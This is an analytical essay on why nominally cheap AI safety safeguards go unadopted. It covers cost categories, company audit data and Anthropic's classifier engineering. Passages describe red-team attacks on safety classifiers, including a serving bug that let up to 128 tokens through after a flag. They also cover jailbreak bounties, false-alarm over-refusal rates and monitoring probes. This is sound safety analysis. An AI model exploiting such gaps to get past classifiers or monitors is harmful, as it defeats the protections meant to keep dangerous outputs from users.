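# Why nominally cheap AI safety fixes go unadopted

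## What does it mean to call a safeguard cheap?

In AI safety, a safeguard (or fix) is a specific change to how a developer trains, tests, releases or runs an AI system, made to lower some risk. Many safeguards cost little compared with the systems they protect, and arguments about how AI could go well rely heavily on that low cost. Holden Karnofsky, who works at the AI company Anthropic, makes one such argument in a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He thinks a developer that worries about risk can invent safety measures cheap enough for its less worried rivals to adopt. Whether cheap safeguards get adopted depends partly on which costs people count when they call them cheap.

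One such safeguard is filtering the training data. A language model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, when its developer trains it on hundreds of millions of documents. A developer that does not want the model to help with biological weapons can remove documents on the relevant biology beforehand. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* on models of 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They searched every document for terms from a list of suspect words and kept the roughly 92% with few or none without further checks. In the fuller version, a small classifier, a program trained to sort text, then screened the rest. The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics and did no worse on unrelated tests. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the knowledge, more than ten times what earlier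 safeguards could withstand.

The filtering was very cheap. The classifier used an estimated 0.83% of the computing that went into training, and the full run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips. That comes to 2,880 chip-hours, or less than $9,000 at an assumed rent of $3 an hour. The share should be even smaller for a larger model, because the computing needed for filtering depends only on the amount of text, while training also takes more computing as the model grows.

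The $9,000 does not include the cost of building the filter. The word list came from a collection of 24,453 documents on hazardous biology, and O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of over $200,000 for the project that produced that collection, its companion datasets and the accompanying tests. The classifier was trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, some of which experts had to label. The stricter version of the filter removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, and the researchers accept that a loss on this scale may change a model in ways that standard tests miss. The $9,000 also excludes the time a company with a launch date spends deciding whether to change its training data at all.

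### Nominal price and full cost

The *nominal price* of a safeguard is the direct cost of building and running it, which covers computing (such as chip rental), licences, labelling and the time of the people who write it. The *full cost* is the nominal price plus four other items, which are harder to quantify.

*Integration cost* is the work and risk of fitting a safeguard into a live system and into other teams' routines, and of keeping it working there. Google DeepMind researchers wanted to use probes to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are tiny classifiers that run on a model's internal activity and need almost no extra computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that the existing designs failed on long inputs, so the team had to devise new ones.

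*Attention cost* is the time and goodwill of decision-makers that a safeguard uses up, before and after they approve it. *Ten people on the inside* (2025), by Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety group Redwood Research, imagines a few worried employees at a careless AI company. Shlegeris expects their colleagues to roll back any measure that makes someone else's work harder.

*Competitive cost* is what a developer loses in users, revenue, speed or performance relative to rivals that don't use the safeguard. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with tighter restrictions than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, observed that the two rivals were used more widely, but added that the products also differed in other ways.

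*Coordination cost* is what it takes for several developers to agree on a safeguard, adopt it together and check that the others have done so. Text watermarking, which puts a hidden statistical pattern into a model's output, would probably need such an agreement, because users who dislike the mark can switch to a developer that leaves it out.

Leike divides the costs differently. His "alignment tax" consists of lost performance, development effort and delay before release. Development effort corresponds to the nominal price and part of the integration cost. Lost performance and delay are largely competitive costs, but he points out that a company with no rivals would dislike them too, because customers pay less for a weaker model and each day of delay loses sales. His scheme omits managers' attention, which is a real gap if Shlegeris is right about how companies work. It does show that these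 costs change over time. By Leike's account, OpenAI took about nine months to turn the raw model GPT-3 into one that follows instructions, and about three months to do the same for a later model with the code and data already in hand.

A safeguard also needs an *owner*, meaning a person or team with the duty, authority and budget to put it in place and maintain it. Without an owner, nobody is in a position to take on the expense and work the safeguard requires, even though the lack of an owner does not itself add to either.

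### What counts as adoption

*Adoption* here means that a safeguard is in working use on the systems it is meant for. DeepMind's probes meet this definition because they now run in versions of Gemini that the public uses. Data filtering meets it in one area, models trained on genetic and protein sequences, where *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls it the safeguard of choice. The developers of one such model, Evo 2, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes plants, fungi and animals) from its training data, and the developers of ESM3-open excluded a large set of viral proteins. Adoption does not imply that a safeguard works well. Until that 2026 study, nobody had tested how well filtering resists tampering in biological models.

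Neither publishing a safeguard nor piloting it counts as adoption. O'Brien and colleagues released their code and filtered models, but they built the models for research and did not train them to compete with others of the same size. A company may also try a safeguard on a test model or part of its traffic, learn that it works, and go no further.

A promise to adopt a safeguard is the easiest thing to mistake for adopting it. In 2023 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping them. The average was 53%, and the best company, OpenAI, reached 83.3%. On the commitment to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy, the average was 17%, and 11 companies got zero. A company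 with excellent security would also get zero if it published nothing about it, so these scores don't prove that the 11 companies had no security. Data filtering is also hard to verify. By 2025 several *frontier developers*, the companies that train models at or near the limit of current capability, had said that they filter harmful text. But according to O'Brien and colleagues, none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they judged the result, so outsiders can't tell whether the filtering is thorough or token.

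### When a firm adopts

The decision itself fits into one line of algebra. Let H be the expected harm that a safeguard avoids in a year, s the share of that harm that the firm would itself bear, B any private benefit, and C the full cost for the year. A firm that weighs all this correctly adopts the safeguard when

s × H + B > C.

For a firm to gain from adopting a safeguard, its own share of the avoided harm plus its other benefits, B, must exceed the full cost. B can be large. Leike reports that human raters preferred a version of InstructGPT, the instruction-following model, to a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to do the training regardless of its effect on safety.

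For society as a whole, s drops out, and the safeguard is worth having when H + B > C. (Society's C is somewhat lower than the firm's, because revenue that moves to a rival is a loss to the firm but not to society.) The difference between the two conditions is an *externality*, a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the decision-maker.

Suppose a safeguard cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by 1 in 10,000, so H is $10 million a year. Suppose also that B is zero and that the firm would bear 5% of the harm, through damages, lost customers and so on. A firm with only $5 billion to lose could not bear more than that, because bankruptcy limits what anyone can collect from it. Its stake is then $500,000 a year. If the safeguard's only cost is its nominal price of $200,000 a year, the firm adopts it and gains $300,000. If integration work adds $500,000, the full cost is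 $700,000 and the firm would lose $200,000, so it declines, even though society would have gained $9.3 million.

The table gives the firm's yearly gain or loss for other values of s and the integration cost, with the nominal price fixed at $200,000.

| Share of harm the firm bears | No integration cost | $500,000 | $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −$100,000 | −$600,000 | −$1.1 million |
| 5% | +$300,000 | −$200,000 | −$700,000 |
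| 10% | +$800,000 | +$300,000 | −$200,000 |
| 25% | +$2.3 million | +$1.8 million | +$1.3 million |

For the firm that has just declined, integration cost and its share of the harm, s, matter equally. It is $200,000 short, and it would break even if integration became 40% cheaper (down to $300,000) or if s rose by 40% (up to 7%). Beyond that, s can make a much larger difference. Better engineering can save this firm at most $500,000, whereas each extra percentage point of s is worth $100,000, and s could rise by 95 points. If s is below 2%, the firm's stake does not cover even the nominal price, and no saving on integration will help. But s is also much harder to change. A good engineer may be able to halve an integration bill in a few months, while s depends on courts, insurers and legislatures.

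The example makes the firm's decision too easy by supplying a probability. Nobody can measure a change of 1 in 10,000 in the yearly chance of something that has never happened, and an estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If the true figure is 1 in 100,000, the firm's stake is $50,000 and it should decline the safeguard even at the nominal price, although society would still gain $800,000. The integration bill is far less speculative than the risk estimate, so a manager who compares them will probably trust the bill.

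### Free insulation in Michigan

A fix with a nominal price of zero may still go unused. Energy economists have a good test of this. The US Weatherization Assistance Program pays for insulation, new furnaces, draught-proofing and similar work in the homes of low-income families, who pay nothing. In *Are the Non-Monetary Costs of Energy Efficiency Investments Large?*, Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram (2015) sampled more than 30,000 Michigan households that appeared to be eligible for work worth about $5,000 a home. They encouraged about a quarter of the households, chosen at random, to apply. The rest were free to apply, but the researchers did not contact them.

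To encourage families to take part, field workers, many of them hired from the same neighbourhoods, made almost 7,000 house visits, backed by 23,500 automated calls. Families then had to find utility bills, proof of earnings, social security documents and the deed to the house. Staff made another 9,000 phone calls and 2,700 visits to help with this paperwork, and sometimes drove people to the agency's office.

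In the encouraged group, 15% of households applied and almost 6% had the work done, compared with 2% and less than 1% of the other households. The companion study, *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?* (Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram, 2018), puts the campaign's cost at around $475,000, or a little over $55 for each household in the encouraged group. The campaign raised the share of households that had the work done by about five percentage points, so persuasion cost about $1,100 for each additional household that accepted the free work ($55 ÷ 0.05).

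Fowlie and colleagues suggest that the burdens the campaign could not remove, such as meeting contractors and having a construction crew in the house, outweighed the expected benefits for most families. That is plausible, but the 6% figure overstates families' reluctance, because well over half of the encouraged households that applied never got the work. The 2018 paper describes waits of over a year, missed appointments and a funding deadline that the agencies could not meet. The application rate of 15% is a fairer measure of what people wanted, though it is still low.

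The improvements also saved less energy than their promoters believed, about 30% of what the engineering model projected, and on average they cost about twice what they saved. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a family that paid nothing stood to save between $1,500 and $3,600 over the life of the improvements. Still, it was reasonable for a householder to distrust the leaflet on the door. Promoters of an AI safeguard can overestimate H in the same way.

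Companies also turn down nominally cheap improvements, even though they have staff to fill in forms. *Is There an Energy Efficiency Gap?* (Allcott and Greenstone, 2012) describes a US Department of Energy programme that gave small and medium-sized firms free energy audits. The firms turned down nearly half of the investments that the auditors expected to pay for themselves quickly. Their reasons included a lack of staff to analyse or carry out the change, inconvenience to personnel, and suspected problems with equipment. In the terms used here, these are attention and integration costs.

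### Three explanations for an unused fix

Allcott and Greenstone also offer a model that helps to sort the possible reasons. In their version a buyer chooses the efficient appliance when γS − ξ > c. S is the value today of the future savings on energy, c is the extra purchase price, and ξ stands for costs that an outside analyst does not see. The symbol γ is the weight that the buyer gives to the savings: 1 if the buyer takes full account of them, less if he or she is badly informed or not paying attention. Harm to other people from energy use enters separately, as an addition to the price of energy that the buyer never faces. Carried over to AI safeguards, the condition becomes

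γ × (s × H + B) > N + X,

where N is the nominal price and X is the sum of the integration, attention, competitive and coordination costs.

One explanation for an unused fix is that adopting it involves large costs that the listed price omits. The firm is then right to decline the fix given its own interests, and if those costs are large enough, declining is also right for society. If this explanation is correct, better tools would raise adoption, but warnings about risk would not.

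Another possibility is that s, the firm's share of the harm, is small. The firm understands both the fix and the danger, but passes up the fix because most of the harm would fall on others. More information wouldn't help here either. Liability, insurance or law would help, as would anything else that makes the firm bear more of the harm or requires it to adopt the fix.

Or the firm may be making a mistake. With γ below 1, it passes up a fix that would save it more than the fix costs, even counting only its own losses. In the worked example, before the integration work was included, the firm's stake was $500,000 and the price was $200,000, so any γ under 0.4 would have prevented adoption. This is the hopeful case, because the firm might need only a memo, a deadline or someone responsible for the fix. Outsiders can easily confuse it with a split incentive, where one team would bear the cost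 of a change and another would benefit.

*Assessing the Energy-Efficiency Gap* (Gerarden, Newell and Stavins, 2017) similarly divides explanations of the energy puzzle into market failures, behavioural explanations, and errors of modelling and measurement. Externalities are a market failure, inattention is behavioural, and unlisted costs and inflated estimates of the benefit are measurement errors.

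A refusal can have more than one of these causes. The firm that declined at a full cost of $700,000 did so because integration was expensive and because it bore only 5% of the harm, and changing either would have changed its decision. A worse problem is that unlisted costs can explain any refusal. Allcott and Greenstone criticize analysts who assume that people are well informed and conclude that, if they decline, the hidden costs must be large. As long as those costs go unmeasured, no refusal can count against that argument. Asking people for their reasons doesn't help much, because a manager who never considered the fix can also say that there was no staff for it. It is more useful to change one term and observe the result, as the Michigan experiment did when it removed much of the paperwork and lack of information but still required a construction crew.

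## Are cheap AI safeguards really going unused?

No public register records which AI companies use which safeguards. The closest thing to one is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators. The Institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, press reports and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, each deciding how to weight the indicators. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. Elon Musk's xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

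The grades mix cheap measures with very expensive ones, so they are little help here. The appendices are more useful, because they list the evidence company by company. Four of the indicators have a low nominal price:

- publishing the company's whistleblowing policy, which tells staff how to report a danger and protects them from retaliation;
- publishing system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot before any user types a word;
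- publishing a behaviour specification, a document on how a model should act, especially when instructions or values conflict;
- running a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find and report flaws.

These are safeguards in a loose sense, since they work mostly by helping other people catch a company's mistakes. A company adopts the three documents by publishing them, so outsiders can easily check whether it has done so.

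| Company | Whistleblowing policy | System prompts | Behaviour specification | Bug bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Published | Published for its own apps | Published | Yes, private |
| OpenAI | Published | No | Published | Yes, by invitation or application |
| Google DeepMind | No | No | No | Yes, open |
| Meta | No | No | Promised | Privacy and security flaws only |
| xAI | No | Published | No | Conventional security flaws only |
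| Z.ai (China) | No | No | No | None found |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | No | No | No | None found |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | None found |
| Mistral | No | No | No | None found |

Even counting the two narrow bounties, the companies have adopted these measures in only 11 of 36 possible cases. Anthropic and OpenAI account for seven of the 11.

Publishing a system prompt may be the cheapest safety measure an AI company can take, because the text already exists and someone only has to paste it onto a web page whenever it changes. Anthropic has published the prompts for its website and phone apps since August 2024. This does not cover the service that other software firms build on, and it leaves out the descriptions of the model's tools. xAI began publishing its prompts after unauthorised changes to the prompt led its chatbot Grok to censor political content in February 2025 and make racially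 charged statements that May.

A behaviour specification takes more work. OpenAI's is about 28,000 words long and went through six versions between May 2024 and December 2025. Anthropic rewrote its own, which it calls a constitution, in January 2026.

Bug bounties are the most widespread of the four measures and probably cost the most in cash. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets past a model's safeguards. In spring 2026 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person whose jailbreak got GPT-5.5 through all five of its biological test questions, and Google pays up to $20,000 for flaws in its AI products. Ten top awards a year at Anthropic's rate would come to $350,000, before the company paid anyone to read the reports. Meta's programme covers flaws such as tricks that extract training data, while xAI's explicitly excludes model behaviour and AI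 safety. (In its summary the Future of Life Institute credits Meta with a bounty that covers catastrophic risks, but its detailed entry for Meta describes only privacy and security flaws.)

A company may have a whistleblowing policy without publishing it. The Institute also scored these policies out of 10 for quality, using survey answers as well as public documents. Google, which publishes no policy, scored 5.6, between Anthropic's 5.7 and OpenAI's 5.4. Mistral says it has a policy but scored 0.5, because the Institute gives no points where it has no information. Even the better policies seem to lack some inexpensive features. Only OpenAI got any credit for acknowledging a report within seven days, and no company got any for monitoring retaliation in the year after an investigation closes.

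Little has changed since the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which used evidence up to 8 November 2025. Anthropic has since published its whistleblowing policy, as it had promised. The Institute had urged Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud to publish theirs and DeepSeek to start a bug bounty, but seven months later none of them had done so. Anthropic and xAI publish system prompts, and none of the other seven companies has started to. Meta, which ignored the winter survey, answered this one, while xAI stopped answering. Seven of the eight companies in both editions scored lower overall in 2026, but the top three fell by less than a tenth of a point. The Institute had also added indicators on safety incidents and military work, so a lower score does not mean that a company dropped a safeguard.

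### Commitments and published policies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* covers more companies (16) but is older, with public evidence up to the end of 2024. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, averaged 74% across all the commitments, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%. Ordinary software companies have rewarded outsiders for reporting flaws for years, but the average score on that commitment was 34.4%, and eight of the 16 companies scored zero.

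Some of the zeros mean little. Several signatories hardly develop models, so they unsurprisingly publish nothing about protecting model weights.

Published safety policies, in which a developer explains how it will test for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them, have been adopted more widely. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counts 12 companies with such a policy in December 2025. Sixteen companies had promised one at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more did so later. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six signatories that have published nothing of the kind, including Mistral and Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai. IBM and Samsung have published related documents that METR does not count.

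Twelve of the 20 companies that voluntarily promised to publish a safety policy have done so, which is a good result given that no company had published one before September 2023. The contents are less impressive. All 12 policies describe safeguards for released models, but only eight include conditions for halting development, and by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their pledges to pause.

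*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 policies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 54%. At least one company has already put each of the practices behind that score in writing, so it is hard for its competitors to call them impractical.

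The gap between the imaginary copycat and the median company is widest on risk governance, which concerns who makes decisions and who checks them. The copycat would score 75% on governance, against a median of 20%, and 39% on risk analysis, against a median of 17%. One reason may be that governance needs less invention. Older industries have long had risk officers and internal auditors, while some methods for analysing AI risk do not exist yet. Even so, seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was also zero. Hiring a risk executive is not as cheap as it looks, because one with real authority can delay a launch.

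Stelling and colleagues scored what companies wrote, which can differ from what they did. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a disputed case at Google from February 2026. Google's safety policy promises new evaluations when an update brings meaningful new capabilities or a material gain in performance. Google then released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro model. Outsiders cannot settle such a dispute, so METR's count of 12 covers promises, whether or not companies kept them.

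### Cheap measures that did spread

Some inexpensive measures are nearly universal. By the end of 2024, all 16 signatories of the White House commitments had published information about what their models could do, and all but Apple had listed unsuitable uses for them. Publishing what a model can do is also marketing, and the researchers say market forces clearly encourage it.

Marking AI-generated images and audio has spread too. The eight signatories that make such models averaged 83.9% on this commitment, higher than the average for all 16 companies on any other. The average for all 16 on this one was 92.2%, but half of them got full marks because they make no such models. Many signatories use Content Credentials, a standard for attaching a record of a file's origin to the file. Six of the eight sit on the steering committee of the coalition that runs the standard, so they helped write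 the rules they follow. It is also a weak safeguard, because users can remove the record, deliberately or by accident.

OpenAI and Anthropic regularly publish reports on criminals and state-backed groups they have caught misusing their models. These reports take real investigative work. Yet OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute it has no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident. Writing one would take an afternoon, but the company would lose discretion over what to disclose and when.

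Almost all AI companies have adopted certain cheap safeguards, and a few leading companies have adopted many of the rest, so it would be wrong to say that the industry ignores them. But several companies have adopted very few that outsiders can see.

Like the White House study, the other audits reward disclosure. The Institute accepts that it cannot verify what companies tell it, and it does not try to assess how well they protect model weights, because they rarely disclose enough. The audits also overlap. SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues did their work, supplied the indicators and much of the evidence for the Institute's grades on safety policies, so agreement between the two audits is weaker confirmation than it seems.

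### Does price predict adoption?

None of the audits recorded what any measure costs, but a few measures can be ranked roughly by nominal price, and the cheapest of these is the least common. Two of the nine companies in the Index publish their system prompts, which only involves pasting text onto a web page. Five run some kind of bug bounty, which costs more. Testing by outsiders before release costs more still. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each given evaluators more than two weeks of access to unreleased models, and both offer to pay them. Four of the nine companies arrange such tests.

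Nominal price explains the differences between companies even less well. Pasting a text file costs Google no more than it costs Anthropic. Company size doesn't explain them either, because Google and Meta could easily afford all four measures in the table, but each has only one.

Full cost may be a better explanation. Asking ordinary users for permission before training on their conversations needs little more than a change to a default setting, but all nine companies train on such conversations by default. Anthropic used to ask first and stopped in August 2025. The likely reason is that the data is valuable, so a company that asks first could fall behind its competitors even though the safeguard is nearly free to implement. Publishing a system prompt may also put a company at a disadvantage if it gives rivals and attackers something to study. Nobody has measured these costs, though, and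 as with the energy puzzle, companies' refusal alone doesn't show that the costs are large.

Buck Shlegeris, who imagined the few worried employees at a careless AI company, has since explained when the burden a safeguard places on a developer should matter and when it should not. His 2026 Redwood Research essay, *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, starts with a developer that will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. "Usefulness" means whatever the developer wants from its AI, such as revenue or speed.

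A developer may share the beliefs of the person proposing a safeguard but be in a hurry, perhaps because a rival it distrusts is a year behind. It will pick the measures that remove the most risk for each unit of usefulness lost. A developer that cares much less about the risk may adopt the same measures if it fears losing valuable staff, because it may let them choose changes up to some total loss of usefulness. In both cases, someone who understands the risk chooses the measures, so a safeguard that reduces usefulness less is more likely to be adopted.

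The model fails when the developer acts to satisfy people with other beliefs or priorities, such as regulators, the public or employees who have not thought much about the subject. The developer then ranks measures by approval earned per unit of usefulness lost (a/c) instead of risk removed per unit of usefulness lost (r/c).

An invented example shows how much this can matter. A developer will give up at most 10 units of usefulness and has three options.

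| Measure | Cost (c) | Risk removed (r) | Approval earned (a) | r/c | a/c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal monitoring that outsiders cannot see | 4 | 8 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Published safety policy | 5 | 3 | 6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Public advisory board | 5 | 2 | 5 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

A developer that wants to reduce risk chooses the monitoring and the policy, which together cost 9 and remove 11 units of risk. One that wants approval chooses the policy and the board, which cost 10 and remove only 5. Halving the cost of the monitoring will not change the second developer's choice, because the monitoring still earns no approval.

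Shlegeris suspects that this second situation may be the more important one. Besides cost, it matters there whether outsiders can understand a request (its legibility) and verify that the company has met it, and whether some constituency wants it. In principle, a regulator could restore the link between cost and safety by capping the yearly risk of an AI takeover and letting the company choose its measures. He doubts this will happen, because he expects companies to run risks of 10% or 20% a year, and a government that believed such figures would do something far more drastic than argue over the cap. He still advises researchers to avoid expensive and inconvenient designs, but now puts more weight on getting companies to accept larger sacrifices.

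The indicators give his argument some support. The best example is xAI's publication of its system prompt. This took no more effort in May 2025 than it would have a year earlier, but by then Grok's behaviour had caused two public scandals, and the company had people to reassure. When the Institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, the latest update was from December, so the practice may have lapsed. The Seoul promise also fits. Governments wanted a specific document that anyone could look for, and 12 of 20 companies produced one, although it takes far more work than publishing a prompt. Customers are the constituency for information about what models can do, and all 16 White House signatories provide it.

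Whistleblowing policies fit this pattern less well. A published policy is easy to understand and verify, and it has support among the companies' own staff, some of whom campaigned publicly in 2024 for a right to warn about AI risks. Still, only two of the nine companies have published one. Companies may be holding back more because of the control they would give up than because the policies lack an audience. Meta, for example, has used a non-disparagement agreement to stop a former director from promoting a critical memoir. A company that values that kind of control over its critics has a reason to be wary of whistleblower protections, even if they cost little to write.

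The test is also biased in Shlegeris's favour. Auditors can count only the measures they can see, so verifiable safeguards will look more common than hidden ones even if companies choose on price alone. A fair test would need a list of nearly free safeguards that no outsider can observe, and an insider at each company to say which ones the company uses. If companies used most of them, price would matter more than his argument suggests.

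## Why can a small change be expensive to build in?

Among the costs that a nominal price leaves out, integration is the easiest for outsiders to observe, because engineers sometimes publish what they had to do. Anthropic has published two such accounts of one safeguard, a set of classifiers meant to stop its Claude models from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote a "constitution", which lists permitted and forbidden subjects, and had a language model produce examples of both. They then used these examples to train one classifier to check users' prompts and another to check the model's answers.

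Anthropic invited 405 outsiders to attack the prototype for prizes of up to $15,000, and in more than 3,000 hours of trying, nobody got reasonably full answers to all ten test questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, so no company could have sold a product that relied on it.

### From prototype to product

Researchers can test a classifier on saved conversations without another team's help. To use it to protect customers, they need access to the serving system, the software that passes requests to the model and returns its answers. A different team usually runs that system, and its engineers have to find computing capacity for the classifier and connect it to every route a request can take to the model.

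Avoiding delay also takes work. Chatbot users watch an answer appear word by word, and a classifier that waited for the last word would leave them with an empty screen until then. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained theirs to predict, after every token (a word or part of one), whether the whole answer would be harmful, and to cut it off if so. The researchers had to devise a training method for this, and the serving engineers had to run a second program that keeps pace with the model.

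A classifier produces a score, and someone must choose the threshold at which it blocks. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. For one public collection of multi-turn conversations, the limit was an extra 0.5% of wrongful refusals. Researchers can run this search, but setting the limit is a business decision, because product managers and support staff deal with the customers the classifier blocks.

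Testing has to cover the software around the classifier too. One outside attacker appeared to have found a universal jailbreak because a programming error let up to 128 more tokens, perhaps 100 words, reach the user after the classifier had flagged the answer. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed the error.

A live classifier can fail like any other part of the service. Engineers on call must then restore it, possibly at night, and managers must decide beforehand whether to let requests through unchecked or block them until it is fixed. Letting them through removes the protection, but blocking them causes an outage for every customer.

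A safety fix needs upkeep once the next model arrives. Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, was better at hacking than earlier public models, so Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for its cybersecurity classifiers and accepted that they would block some harmless work. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), these classifiers raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but they are still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5.

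Classifier coverage can also lapse without anyone noticing. The blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed overlooking a gap in its chemical and biological classifiers for eleven months. The Next Web headlined its article on the same report *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026), Anthropic's second paper on the classifiers, lists what each of its 29 authors did. Fourteen worked on infrastructure for the classifiers and probes, six developed the detection methods (two people did both), and three worked on attack testing. These counts suggest that more people worked on building the safeguard into the product than on inventing it, though they don't measure hours.

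### False alarms at scale

Suppose a service handles one billion requests a day, nearly all of them legitimate, and its filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of the legitimate ones. It would then block about a million legitimate requests a day. If each took a minute to review, one day's blocks would take about 16,700 hours, which is eight hours of work for about 2,080 people.

Nearly all of that work would be wasted, because dangerous requests are rare. If one request in a million is dangerous, there are 1,000 dangerous requests a day. If the filter catches 95% of them, it blocks 950 dangerous requests and a million harmless ones, so about one alarm in 1,050 is real. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.05% would spare half a million harmless requests a day, but only about one alarm in 530 would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the filter could block at most about one harmless request in a million.

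Laboratory tests can hide this problem. A researcher who tries the same filter on 1,000 dangerous questions and 1,000 harmless ones will see it block about 950 of the dangerous questions and one of the harmless ones, and may reasonably conclude that the filter is ready to use.

The table applies Anthropic's published refusal rates to the same imaginary billion requests.

| Version | Share refused | Refusals per billion requests |
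|---|---|---|
| First prototype | 44% | 440 million |
| Improved version covering the same weapons | 1.74% | 17.4 million |
| 2025 version for chemical weapons only | 0.38% extra | 3.8 million extra |
| Previous generation, as measured in the 2026 paper | 0.073% | 730,000 |
| 2026 successor | 0.05% | 500,000 |

These versions guarded different models, and some covered different subjects, so the table shows only the rough scale of the improvement. The 0.38% comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. Sharma and colleagues also found a more noticeable increase in false alarms on chemistry questions, so a rate that looks negligible across all users may still annoy a chemistry teacher.

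The largest reductions in refusals came from fairly simple changes. After the prototype, Sharma and colleagues greatly lengthened the list of permitted subjects, reset the thresholds and trained on more varied examples. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in refusals between the two generations, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues found that the older system's rate had already fallen to 0.073%, so by their figures most of the drop came before the new design.

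### Cutting the computing bill

The new design had a larger effect on computing costs. The 2025 chemical-weapons version added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, even though Sharma and colleagues had already switched to classifiers built on a smaller model. A company that spends $100 million a year running a model would pay another $23.7 million. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the overhead and the refusals limited the system's use.

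The first change replaced two classifiers, one for prompts and one for answers, with a single classifier that judged both together. Attackers had found ways to make a prompt and its answer look harmless when judged separately. The single classifier was harder to fool, but it needed 50% more computation than the pair.

The researchers then put a smaller classifier in front of it, which needed about a third as much computing. The smaller classifier screened all the traffic and passed on about 10%. Its alarms led only to a second check, not a refusal, so it could raise many false ones. Together with newer underlying models and faster software, this arrangement cut computing to 28% of what the old system used. The small classifier accounted for about 77% of what remained, since it processed every conversation.

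So they replaced it with a probe, a tiny classifier of the kind DeepMind built for Gemini. They estimate that on one openly available model, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe sends about 5.5% of the traffic to the larger classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores decides those cases. On the imaginary service, the probe would flag 55 million requests a day, of which the second check would refuse 500,000.

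Before relying on these figures, the team ran the system for a month in shadow mode, scoring real traffic without blocking anything. It used 3.5% as much computing as the old system. Anthropic puts the overhead at about 1% of the cost of running the model, so the company in the example would pay about $1 million a year instead of $23.7 million.

Using a probe lowered the nominal cost of Anthropic's safeguard but required more integration work. A separate classifier can run beside almost any model, whereas a probe works on the internal activity of one particular model. The serving system therefore has to make that activity available, and researchers have to train a new probe when the model changes. This is worthwhile for a company with Anthropic's traffic, but a small developer would need much of the same engineering and would save far less.

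### Can a useful safeguard leave other teams alone?

A safety team might try to avoid this work by choosing measures that don't affect what other teams do. Shlegeris recommends this for the worried employees in *Ten people on the inside*. He doesn't mind a complicated technique if only one team has to deal with the complications, but he thinks anything closely tied to other people's work has to be very simple.

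Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind called this his biggest objection to the essay. In the comments he argued that there are "approximately zero" useful measures that don't make anyone's workflow harder, and that Shlegeris was probably underestimating how complex and constrained production systems are. The reply was that Shah was generalising from Google, whose systems are more complicated than most, and that the scenario mostly concerned AI used inside the company.

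Shah conceded that a team could monitor internal use asynchronously, checking records afterwards without holding anything up. He expected this to make some work slightly harder, and thought the team could combine it with analyses that the company would find useful. One of the burdens he had in mind was having to pester colleagues for information. He said information flows badly in any fast-moving organisation of more than a thousand people, though he allowed that he might be relying too heavily on his experience at Google. He was still willing to bet that more staff at Anthropic and OpenAI would agree than disagree.

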